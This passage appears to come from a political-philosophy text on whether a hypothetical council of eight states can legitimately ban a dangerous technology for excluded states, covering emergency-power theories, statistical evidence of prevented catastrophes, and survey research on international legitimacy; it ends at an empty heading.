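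An excluded state that copied this strategy would seek the forbidden technology as a bargaining tool and increase the danger the council exists to reduce. The 185 would do better to look for leverage elsewhere. Paying for inspections in stages would give them some, but withholding payment would reduce inspections, which would hurt them too. If they jointly controlled a mineral the technology needed, they could refuse to sell it until the eight accepted an independent tribunal. The delay would cost the members' companies money without making an accident more likely.

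## Does the threat of catastrophe justify exceptional authority?

The eight could refuse to negotiate over an independent tribunal by saying that the danger leaves no time for it. Governments often say the same in wars and epidemics. They then cite the emergency to claim exceptional authority, which is power beyond an institution's normal legal limits.

### The emergency argument

The council's version of the argument has four premises:

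1. The harm that threatens the world is vast.
2. Ordinary procedure is too slow to prevent it, or would leak information that makes it more likely.
3. The remedy works only if most states are excluded.
4. The gain outweighs the wrong done to those states.

If all four are true, the eight may impose their ban without the consent they would normally need.

An annual risk of 0.5% gives a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 years (1 − 0.995²⁰). The council claims it would lower the annual risk to 0.3%, which reduces the 20-year chance to 5.8%, a difference of 3.7 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill half of the world's 8 billion people, that difference amounts to nearly 150 million fewer expected deaths. The first premise is therefore hard to dispute if the estimates are right.

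The second premise matters because an open treaty with an annual risk of 0.32% would bring the 20-year risk down to 6.2%, almost as low as the 5.8% if the council stayed in charge for all 20 years. If the treaty took five years to negotiate and the world simply waited for it, the 20-year risk would be 7.1%. If the council acted for those five years and then gave way to the treaty, the risk would be 6.1%. Slow negotiations are a good reason for the eight to act first, but most of the benefit does not depend on their staying in charge.

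Each additional government that learns how the technology works could leak a design, and this may always be true. That is a reason to keep designs from the 185 excluded states, but not to exclude them from decisions. Citizens of nuclear-armed democracies vote on defence policy without learning how to build a warhead, and a state could likewise help decide how much risk the world should accept without seeing the designs.

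The danger of the technology is therefore not enough to support the third premise. The eight members would have to show that letting outsiders vote would be dangerous, perhaps because inspectors who found a violation would have to wait for 193 governments to agree on a response. Even then, the members could let inspectors act alone in urgent cases and still share other decisions with outsiders.

People who judge policies only by how many lives they are expected to save will readily accept the fourth premise. Others think that some acts are wrong even when they would save more lives, so they need a reason to make an exception for emergencies.

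### Supreme emergency

The American political theorist Michael Walzer proposed such an exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He holds that armies must not deliberately attack civilians, even to shorten a war. But he allows a government to break this rule in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and horrifying, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. The prospect of an ordinary military defeat is not enough.

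Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. After France fell in 1940, Britain faced a Nazi victory and had few other ways to strike at Germany. Walzer thinks the exception could have covered the bombing then, but lapsed once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Britain had other ways to avoid defeat. Most of the bombing came after that, including the destruction of Dresden in February 1945.

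He also thinks that leaders who break the rule in a supreme emergency still do wrong and carry the guilt for it. The emergency gives them a reason to override their victims' rights, but those rights still exist. On this view, even a fully justified council would owe the 185 an acknowledgement of the wrong and probably some compensation.

The catastrophe the council is meant to prevent is horrifying enough for Walzer's exception, but it is not imminent. With an annual risk of 0.5%, the chance of a catastrophe would take nearly 140 years to reach one half, and in no particular year would the danger be as immediate as the one Britain faced in 1940.

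The eight could reply that imminence matters only as evidence that no other remedy is left. A dangerous technology, for example, might have to be controlled decades before it causes a disaster. This is a reasonable amendment to Walzer's test. But the eight would then have to show that this is the last chance to act, and they can't do that just by pointing to a risk that stays the same every year.

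### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known case for acting before a danger is visible is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

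His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
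- People and governments have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The council's imagined catastrophe is far worse. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

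In his main example, Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, would then have spread the secret by explaining why research had to stop, but few colleagues would have stopped without an explanation. A government that banned physics research would have had the same problem. This example is the strongest support for the council's claim that open procedure can leak too much, because publishing even the reason for the ban would be dangerous.

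Bostrom thinks that stabilising the world against most such technologies would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output if the annual cost fell to about $140 a person. He also argues that governments may have to build such capacities before they know which technology will require them, because negotiations can take decades, while the warning might come only days before the disaster, or not at all.

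Bostrom's argument does not require the institution that stabilises the world to be legitimate. Under his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose a solution in a dire emergency. The council of eight would meet this standard more easily than any other standard considered so far. But Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis provides one reason for such power, which other reasons might outweigh, and he does not say whether the world should create it.

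One of those other reasons is that the council itself could lead to disaster. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, political progress might end for good. If that outcome were as bad as the catastrophe, a 0.2% annual chance of it would cancel the council's whole benefit.

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and says he has seen no data showing such a trend. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", because rules designed for extreme and unlikely scenarios may work badly in ordinary ones. A clearly dangerous new technology could answer his objection about evidence, but his worry about bad law would still apply to the council if its emergency powers also covered harmless uses, such as medical treatments.

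Unlike Walzer's emergency, the one Bostrom describes may never end. In 1941 anyone could see that Britain's reason for bombing cities was weakening, because it had gained powerful allies. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, but the world would stay vulnerable permanently if nobody could invent a protection against a technology and the technology were never lost. A government allowed to break the normal rules for as long as the danger lasted would then never have to obey them again. Walzer's theory cannot justify that, because it permits an exception only while the normal rule is temporarily impossible to follow.

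### What happens to emergency powers after the crisis

The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen has studied what international organisations do with power they gain in a crisis. His book *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019) contains six case studies from the United Nations Security Council, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Union. His article *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019) calls such gains "authority leaps". Unlike mission creep, in which an organisation expands gradually, they depend on a claim of exceptional need.

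The Security Council expanded its authority in two ways after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. With Resolution 1373, adopted that month, it ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and to freeze terrorists' assets. Until then it had mostly dealt with particular conflicts, but this order was a general and permanent law. It also blacklisted terrorism suspects, who faced severe sanctions and had no court in which to challenge them.

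The Security Council kept the first power. It legislated again in 2004, this time to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and supporters dismissed objections based on the UN Charter as "legal niceties". Opponents had much more success against the blacklists. In 2008 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that European measures implementing the blacklists violated fundamental rights, and struck those measures down. After this and later judgments, the Security Council gradually accepted limits on its power and gave suspects more protection.

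After the WHO took exceptional measures against the respiratory disease SARS in 2003, its member states wrote many of its new powers permanently into the International Health Regulations. But its emergency measures against swine flu provoked a backlash that led to new restrictions. In the euro crisis, the European Central Bank began to act as a lender of last resort to member states and to demand conditions on their budgets in return. According to Kreuder-Sonnen's *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, a summary of the book for the website E-International Relations, this greatly widened the bank's authority.

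Kreuder-Sonnen calls it a ratchet when an emergency power becomes permanent and a rollback when opponents manage to cut it back. He argues that the outcome depends on which side can persuade others that the power is, or is not, proportionate to the threat. Three conditions affect how convincing the arguments are:

- Claims that a power is necessary are more convincing when people see the crisis as intense and lasting.
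- Claims that it works are more convincing when there are clear signs of success.
- Claims that it costs too much are more convincing when it interferes with widely recognised rights of individuals.

The two Security Council cases are a good test of this explanation because most of the permanent members, including the United States, wanted to keep both the power to legislate and the power to blacklist. Their voting power therefore cannot easily explain why only the blacklisting power was cut back. Fear of terrorism was still high when the Council legislated again in 2004, and the new laws mainly restricted states. The main dispute over the blacklists ran from 2006 to 2012, when fear had receded, and it concerned named people who had been denied a hearing.

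Six cases are too few to establish a general law, and the theory explains which arguments persuade people, not which are correct. Still, the theory suggests that the council of eight could keep its powers for a long time, because the danger it cites has no obvious end and its ban applies to states. Its opponents would probably have more success if they talked less about sovereignty and more about patients who died because the ban stopped their treatment.

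Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen also warn, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health* (2014), that once an organisation has emergency powers, it becomes easier to treat more issues as security threats, which then seem to call for emergency powers too. The council might start with one dangerous technology and then claim authority over every field of research that could help someone build it.

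Kreuder-Sonnen thinks international emergency powers can do good. He credits the WHO's assertive response to SARS with saving lives, and contrasts it with the failure to respond well to Ebola in 2014. But he points out that most international organisations have no emergency constitution, meaning rules agreed in advance about who can claim exceptional powers and what limits apply. Their emergency powers therefore tend to be informal and secretive, and strong states can use them for their own purposes. The council has the same defect, since the states that declare the emergency also gain the power.

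### Who may declare an emergency?

The eight might leave the declaration to scientists. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, explain why this may not make it neutral. They criticise the most influential approach to studying existential risk, which they call techno-utopian. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both human extinction and a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Someone who values equality or a stable way of life might be content with such a future, so an expert who calls it a catastrophe is making a moral judgement, though it may look like a scientific finding.

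Cremer and Kemp add that the field's researchers are mostly based in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that very rich donors provide much of its money. They argue that a small group with unusual values should not decide alone which risks everyone else must take, but they do not claim that the researchers' location and funding make them wrong.

This criticism is weak against the council's definition of the danger, since people with almost any values would want to prevent the deaths of half of humanity. Cremer and Kemp themselves think there is wide agreement that extinction would be bad. Their criticism is stronger against the council's estimate of the risk. If the true annual risk were 0.05% without the council and 0.03% with it, the council would reduce the 20-year risk from 1.0% to 0.6%, about a tenth of the benefit it claims. The 185 could not rely on experts chosen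 by the eight to correct such an error.

Cremer and Kemp also warn of the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to strengthen and conceal their own authority. In the United States, the threat of a sudden nuclear attack was used to justify giving the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The study is weak evidence about the council, because it was not about international bodies and governments that rely heavily on emergency powers may also be worse at disaster relief. But it does count against the assumption that concentrated power always makes people safer.

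They are especially critical of Bostrom's surveillance proposal. They say there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the armed forces and technology companies that would run it often create the dangers themselves. They would rather consider banning or delaying dangerous technologies, and note that a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed research in that field. This alternative would be awkward for the eight, because the council forbids the technology only to others.

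Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate proposals for reducing catastrophic risks, and a wider public to approve them. This would be too slow for a danger that became visible only days in advance, and an assembly could not openly discuss a secret design. But it could decide beforehand what would count as an emergency, who could declare one and which powers would follow. Officials could then act quickly under rules the assembly had approved.

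The United Nations tried to create a modest arrangement of this kind. In *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (March 2023), Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing together governments, international agencies, companies and other groups during a global crisis. The General Assembly would have given the Secretary-General standing authority to use it. Before using it, he would have consulted others, including the Assembly's President, and considered how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was.

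The Platform's powers would have been much weaker than the council's. It would have respected every state's sovereignty, and it would mainly have coordinated the response and secured commitments. It would have lasted for a fixed period, and the Secretary-General would have reported regularly to the General Assembly. But he would have decided when to start it and could have extended it.

Governments did not grant the Secretary-General this authority. In the Pact for the Future, adopted on 22 September 2024, they promised a stronger response to global shocks but left him to work within his existing powers. Russia and six other states still objected to the Pact, partly on grounds of sovereignty. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* records that 143 countries sided against Russia's amendment.

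This shows how reluctant governments are to authorise emergency action in advance, and the eight could cite it as proof that the world will not prepare for emergencies by ordinary means. But governments that would not give the Secretary-General standing authority to call a meeting have certainly not agreed to let eight states impose a ban. The vote also suggests that most states do not treat sovereignty as a reason to reject every common response, although the Pact was easier to accept because it is not legally binding.

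### Temporary powers, permanent powers or a lower threshold

The emergency argument can justify temporary exclusive powers if its four premises are true. The eight could immediately ban the most dangerous uses of the technology, keep its designs secret and begin inspections while they negotiated with the other 185 states. But this justification alone would not give those states a duty to obey the eight.

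The argument does not justify permanent exclusion, even if the danger is permanent. A lasting danger is a good reason for a lasting institution, just as a city needs a permanent fire service because it will always have fires. But the claim that there is no time to consult the 185 becomes less convincing each year. After five years, the eight would need to explain why they had not used the time to negotiate. A fixed expiry date would force them to give that explanation, although the Emergency Platform shows that such a date is less effective if the officials who hold the power can extend it themselves.

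A long-lasting danger can still lower the threshold for legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane allow this when having no institution would be "sufficiently grim", provided the institution is likely to correct its faults. The danger should excuse only the faults it makes hard to avoid. It could excuse the council for keeping designs secret or going ahead without every state's agreement, but not for setting looser limits on its members' own companies, because stricter limits would make the world safer.

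The eight would have a stronger case for staying in charge if they offered the 185 a fair treaty and so many states refused it in bad faith that it could not work. They could then argue that ordinary procedure had failed and keep their emergency powers while the offer remained open.

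## How can a body show that it prevented a catastrophe?

Even if the eight kept that offer open, the 185 excluded states could ask how anyone knows that the council has prevented anything. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that it had, because such a period was likely even without a council. The eight would still cite those years as proof that the council works.

### What a clean record is worth

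A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the council has cut the annual risk of catastrophe to 0.3%, the chance of 20 years without one is 94.2% (0.997²⁰). If it has achieved nothing and the risk is still 0.5%, the chance is 90.5% (0.995²⁰). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.04. Someone who initially gave these two possibilities equal odds should now be 51% confident that the council reduced the risk.

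Each further quiet year multiplies the ratio by only about 1.002. A ratio of 20, which would take the same person from 50% to about 95%, would need around 1,500 quiet years. The world would probably not get that many even if the council did everything it claims, because with a 0.3% risk each year, the chance of 1,500 quiet years in a row is about 1%.

A catastrophe would not settle the question either. The chance of at least one in 20 years is 5.8% if the council is effective and 9.5% if it is useless, so a catastrophe should lower the same person's confidence that the council is effective only from 50% to 38%.

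Bigger claims are easier to test. If the council claimed to have cut the risk from 5% a year to 0.3%, 20 quiet years would give a ratio of about 2.6, and reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 60 years. But the years before the council existed are also evidence. If the technology had already been in use for 30 years without a catastrophe, we would have some reason to doubt the 5% figure, since a risk that high leaves only a 21% chance of 30 quiet years.

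Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a risk could be when the event has not occurred. If the annual risk of a catastrophe is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the annual risk. Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects. If none of 300 patients has a stroke, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

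For 20 quiet years, the rule gives an upper bound of 15% a year, slightly above the exact figure of 13.9% because the approximation works best for more than 30 years. Either way, the record is compatible with a risk far higher than the 0.5% the council says the world faced without it. Lowering the bound to 0.5% would take 600 quiet years, and lowering it to 0.3% would take 1,000. Even then, something other than the council might explain the low risk.

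The long peace, the period since 1945 of relatively few large wars between states, raises the same problem. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested whether this period is evidence that the world has become more peaceful. He studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average before 1940, and every 12.8 years afterwards. He simulated many histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, and about 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the real one.

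Clauset calculates that the long peace would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before anyone could distinguish it from chance. He does not rule out a real change, but thinks it cannot have been dramatic. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about wars that kill at least 10 million people, because the average wait between them is 136 years. The United Nations may well have prevented wars, but its defenders cannot show this from the long peace alone.

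### Modelling the world without a treaty

Since a quiet record is weak evidence of prevention, the council would need other evidence. One option is to model what would have happened without the council. Atmospheric scientists have modelled such a "world avoided" for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals which destroy the ozone layer. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world in which production of these chemicals grew by 3% a year. Compared with 1980, that world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065.

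Nobody can observe the world without the Montreal Protocol, but scientists can test a model of it against the real one. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) ran a model of the recent past twice with the same weather. The first run used the real concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals and closely matched satellite measurements of ozone, which is a good reason to trust the second. The second run assumed that production of the chemicals grew by 3% a year after 1987. In that run, a deep ozone hole opened over the Arctic in 2011, and the Antarctic hole was 40% larger by 2013.

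McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues (2019), in *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, added ground measurements of the UV index, a scale of the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin. According to two separate models, the index would have risen by about 20% at middle latitudes between the early 1990s and 2019 without the treaty. Instruments at several sites with clean air showed that it had stayed roughly constant.

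This evidence is unusually good, partly because the chemistry is well understood and partly because ozone changes gradually, so scientists can measure the change every year. Its weakest part is the assumption about what people would have done. The assumed growth of 3% a year is lower than the 3.7% to 4% of the 1970s and 1980s, but Chipperfield and colleagues think it "quite unlikely" that such growth would have continued to the middle of this century, because the mounting damage would have prompted governments to act.

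Their doubt matters for comparative benefit because the simulations compare the Montreal Protocol with no action rather than with the best feasible alternative. If governments would have passed national bans in the 1990s anyway, the treaty's comparative benefit is smaller than the simulations suggest, although it could still be very large.

The council could build its own model by dividing the risk into steps. Suppose that without the council there would be 50 laboratories, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, and that one accident in 100 would become a catastrophe. Multiplying these figures gives an annual risk of 0.5%. If the ban keeps the number of laboratories to 30, the risk falls to 0.3%.

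Outsiders with access to the records could check some of this. They could count the laboratories, and they should find about three serious accidents in ten years. But nobody has seen an accident become a catastrophe, so the one-in-100 chance is a guess. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the council's benefit is a tenth of what it claims. The figure of 50 laboratories is also a guess, because it depends on what governments would have done without the ban. If they would have built only 30, the ban has achieved nothing.

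### Comparing states inside and outside a treaty

If some states are under a rule and others are not, researchers can compare them instead of guessing what would have happened without the rule. This comparison is difficult for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why.

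The main problem is that states choose whether to join the treaty. Some never wanted nuclear weapons, so they give up nothing by signing. Others want them but sign under pressure, and inspections then hold them back. Still others sign under one government and regret it under the next. Researchers cannot tell these states apart, because a state that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it. Weapons programmes are also secret, so it is often unclear when one began or ended. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

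In 2016, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to solve the problem by matching. They estimated how likely each state was to have ratified the treaty in each year, then compared members with very similar non-members. Non-members had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while members had a 1.14% chance. If each year were independent, the chances over ten years would be about 50% for non-members and 11% for members.

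Matching can remove only the differences that researchers can measure. A secret wish for nuclear weapons might make a state both less likely to join and more likely to start a programme, and the treaty would then look more effective than it is. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that such hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but thinks the question may never have a definite answer. Even so, selection does not prove that a treaty is useless, because, as *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues, a treaty can attract states that already intended to comply and still constrain those that join.

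The method would be harder to use on the council, because its ban covers all 185 excluded states and there is no similar group outside it to compare them with. Researchers could check whether states that depend heavily on trade with the eight build fewer laboratories than states less vulnerable to sanctions. But the dependent states might also be poorer and unable to afford a laboratory even without the ban.

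The council could make a better comparison by drawing lots to decide which laboratories its inspectors visit first. If the visited laboratories then had fewer accidents than those still waiting, the inspections would be the likely reason. This would show whether inspections prevent accidents, but not how many of the prevented accidents would have become catastrophes.

The 185 would have good reason to ask for such a test. A review covered 224 studies, and one of its authors told Nautilus that international treaties have "mostly failed to produce their intended effects". Only about 82 of the studies reported results in enough detail for the reviewers to combine them, so that conclusion rests on incomplete evidence.

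### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so they can provide evidence sooner. A near miss is an event that would have become a catastrophe if one more thing had gone wrong, such as a leak that only the last safety barrier stopped. Suppose there are 200 near misses on average for every catastrophe. If the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.5%, there would be an average of one near miss a year, or 20 in 20 years. If the risk is 0.3%, there would be an average of 12 over the same period.

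If outsiders counted 12 near misses in 20 years, the likelihood ratio in the council's favour would be about 6.5, compared with 1.04 for the absence of a catastrophe. This assumes that near misses occur independently and at a steady rate. If they continued at that rate, the ratio would reach 20 after about 32 years, compared with 1,500 years for the absence of a catastrophe.

The count includes only the near misses that staff report. If 20 occur but staff report only 60% of them, the council will also count 12. Staff who fear that a report could close their laboratory have a strong reason not to file one. But if the council persuades them to report honestly, recorded near misses may rise even as the laboratories become safer.

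Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked when a trial finds no harm, and how many patients they studied for how long. Nobody could overlook the death of half of humanity, so only the length of the record matters for the catastrophe itself. The thoroughness of the search matters at least as much for near misses, because they can go unnoticed.

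A fall in near misses is also misleading if the council has prevented the wrong kind. The council might halve the number of small leaks without reducing the risk of a catastrophe from a design fault that gives no warning. There would then be fewer near misses for each catastrophe, so the 200 to 1 ratio would no longer hold.

### Testing whether inspectors find violations

A body can learn how much its inspectors miss by planting violations for them to find. An outside team could set up a mock illegal laboratory, or falsify the shipping records of a restricted component, without telling the inspectors. Airports test their security staff in a similar way.

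If inspectors find 27 of 30 planted violations, their measured detection rate is 90%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Even if they find all 30, the rule of three implies that they could still be missing up to about 10% of violations. If inspectors catch half of the planted violations and find ten real ones in a year, they have probably missed about ten more real ones.

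Such tests cover only the violations that the testers think of. A government that has spent years hiding a laboratory may be harder to catch than a team with a few weeks to prepare. A high score also means little if someone warns the inspectors, or if the eight plant violations that are easy to find. Even catching every violation does not make anyone safer if the rule is pointless.

The Montreal Protocol has faced such a test. After 2012, atmospheric measurements showed that the concentration of CFC-11, one of the chemicals it controls, was falling more slowly than expected. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* attributes this partly to new emissions from eastern China, probably from new production. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, warn that unexpected emissions of several controlled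 chemicals are undermining the treaty's success.

The CFC-11 case shows that scientists can detect a violation without relying on government reports. Nobody knows how many violations there were, so the case can't be used to calculate what share scientists detect. Testers can measure that share by planting violations, because they know how many they planted.

### Too little credit or too much

Officials who prevent disasters may get little credit, even when the benefit is large. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied how American voters respond to federal spending on natural disasters. It combined data on spending, disaster damage and votes from the country's 3,141 counties (except those in Alaska, which does not report votes by county) for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election, it looked at spending over the previous three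 years and allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions that year.

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

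One explanation they consider is that voters cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation. But their results more directly support another explanation, that voters may have been rewarding payments to themselves rather than relief in general. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Relief for whole communities, such as money to clear debris, did not, though its results were also easy to see.

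Newer research suggests that voters do value prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) points out that the older study inferred voters' preferences from election results rather than asking them. It cites a 2023 study that asked people how they would divide $100 million between relief and preparedness; the median answer gave preparedness 48%. It also reports that Americans vote for candidates who put prevention ahead of relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* adds that legislators typically underestimate this support.

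These findings may be compatible. Voters can favour a candidate who promises prevention and still not notice, years later, that it reduced the damage from a flood. If the council depended on the approval of its members' voters, it might neglect dull work, such as checking safety valves, in favour of raids and sanctions that make the news.

The opposite danger is that the council takes credit for every year without a catastrophe. If ten useless bodies were each responsible for preventing a different catastrophe with an annual risk of 0.5%, about nine of them would have a perfect record after 20 years. Their directors might sincerely believe that their work had prevented a catastrophe.

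The eight could interpret almost anything as a success. They might say that a quiet year shows the council is working, and that a near miss shows it caught the danger in time. After a catastrophe, they could say that things would have been worse without it, or that it needed more power. But if they would count every outcome in the council's favour, no outcome is evidence for it.

They could avoid this by saying in advance what would count as failure. For example, they might promise to give up some of the council's powers if there were more than 15 near misses in 20 years. If near misses were fully reported, a council that had cut the risk to 0.3% would pass this test about 84% of the time, and a useless one about 16% of the time. The test would sometimes be wrong, but the 185 would learn much more from it than from the mere absence of a catastrophe.

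### Why results depend on independent checking

Most of the evidence about near misses and inspections would come from the council. Satellite images might help outsiders count large laboratories but would not show how many leaks had reached the last safety barrier. If only the eight can see the accident records, the 185 cannot tell whether near misses have fallen from 20 to 12 or the council has just stopped recording some. They need someone outside the council's control to examine the records, question the staff and plant the violations.

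Independent checking of this kind is a procedure, so it is part of throughput legitimacy. When a body controls the evidence about its own results, its claim to output legitimacy therefore depends on procedure. Buchanan and Keohane valued openness partly as a substitute for facts outsiders cannot see. Here, even a sincere council would need outside checks to know whether it was succeeding.

Checking cannot change whether the council lowers the risk, so someone who thinks only results matter could object to requiring it. An unchecked council might save millions of lives. But the 185 would have little reason to believe it, and Raz holds that subjects must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. The eight would be asking other countries to give up energy and medicine for a benefit that nobody could confirm.

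Outsiders need less access when they can measure results themselves. Scientists can measure the ozone layer without seeing a treaty organisation's files. The argument also supports independent checking more directly than it supports a vote. Auditors could confirm that a council was effective even if the 185 had no say in its decisions, so a defender of output legitimacy could consistently accept auditors while denying the 185 a vote.

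Auditors can count accidents, but they would have to estimate how many laboratories governments would have built without the ban, and how often an accident would become a catastrophe. Honest experts could disagree by a factor of ten, and a difference that large could determine whether the ban is worth the loss of energy and medicine. If the eight choose which estimate to use, they will be judging their own results, even if the auditors are independent.

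## Do people and governments judge international bodies by results or by procedure?

If honest experts could disagree by a factor of ten about what the council of eight achieves, most people in the 185 excluded states would have to judge it with very little information. Political scientists have used surveys to study how people judge real international organisations. This research concerns sociological legitimacy, not the right to rule.

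### How one sentence changes people's confidence

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, ran an experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most read a short favourable statement about an organisation, such as that the United Nations holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the statements probably caused any clear differences between the groups. The experiment had three rounds, covering the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

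| What the statement was about | Procedure or results | Average gain in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

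All six gains were statistically significant. The three statements about results raised confidence by an average of 0.43 points and the three about procedure by 0.38, so neither kind clearly mattered more. The largest gain was about as large as the gap between the control group's confidence in the UN's security work and its confidence in the IMF.

The small gain for an equal say may be only weak evidence against the excluded states' case. Dellmuth and colleagues compared each group only with the control group, so the exact ranking may be partly due to chance. They also used only favourable statements, although people usually react more strongly to bad news. A Filipino who learns that her country has no vote might lose more confidence than she would gain from learning that every country has an equal vote.

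The results also differed between organisations. Five of the six statements raised confidence in the IMF, all except the one about an equal say. Only the statements about openness and domestic democracy had a detectable effect on confidence in the UN's work on military conflict, and no statement had a detectable effect on confidence in its work on climate change. Each round had fewer answers than the whole experiment, so small effects could have gone undetected.

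One explanation Dellmuth and colleagues consider is that people expect more of organisations with more power. The IMF has far-reaching authority over countries that borrow from it, while the UN climate convention has very little. If this is right, people would judge the council on many qualities, because it can keep a whole technology from them.

### Losing a veto

*Towards a More Nuanced Understanding* (Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, 2017) tested whether people object when an international body gains power over their country. It surveyed 1,600 people each in Germany and the United States about a "Global Climate Conference" of more than 190 countries. Some versions of the conference required unanimity, while others let a majority decide. In some versions the national legislature could reject the outcome, and in others the outcome took effect automatically.

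Respondents understood that automatic decisions would leave their country with less control. But those who read either version were about equally likely to say that the conference served an important role in society, or that it should continue to make decisions. People with a strong interest in international politics saw the conference as more legitimate when it had greater authority.

Authority may still make a difference, despite the average results. The 95% confidence intervals include differences of up to 13 percentage points between the weakest and strongest versions of the conference in the United States, and up to 15 in Germany. In other experiments, people had less confidence in organisations described as having extensive authority over their members.

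This experiment gives some reason to doubt a practical objection the eight might raise to a larger council, that voters would never let a treaty with 193 members bind their country unless it had a veto. But every version of the conference gave the respondent's own country a seat. People who accept that their government can lose a vote might still object if it had no vote at all.

### Support for small clubs

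Experiments on climate clubs come closer to testing exclusion. *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC* (Gampfer 2016) reports conjoint experiments with nationally representative samples in the United States and India. Participants judged invented proposals whose features varied at random, so researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. Small climate clubs tended to receive little support, but support rose for certain designs, especially those that combined special benefits for members with sanctions against countries outside.

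Both countries are major emitters that a climate club would want as members, so their citizens could reasonably expect to enjoy the benefits and impose the sanctions. People in the Maldives might see the design differently. If the council made its sanctions harsher and became more popular in the eight, its popularity there would not show that it had treated the 185 fairly.

### Can good results make up for a poor process?

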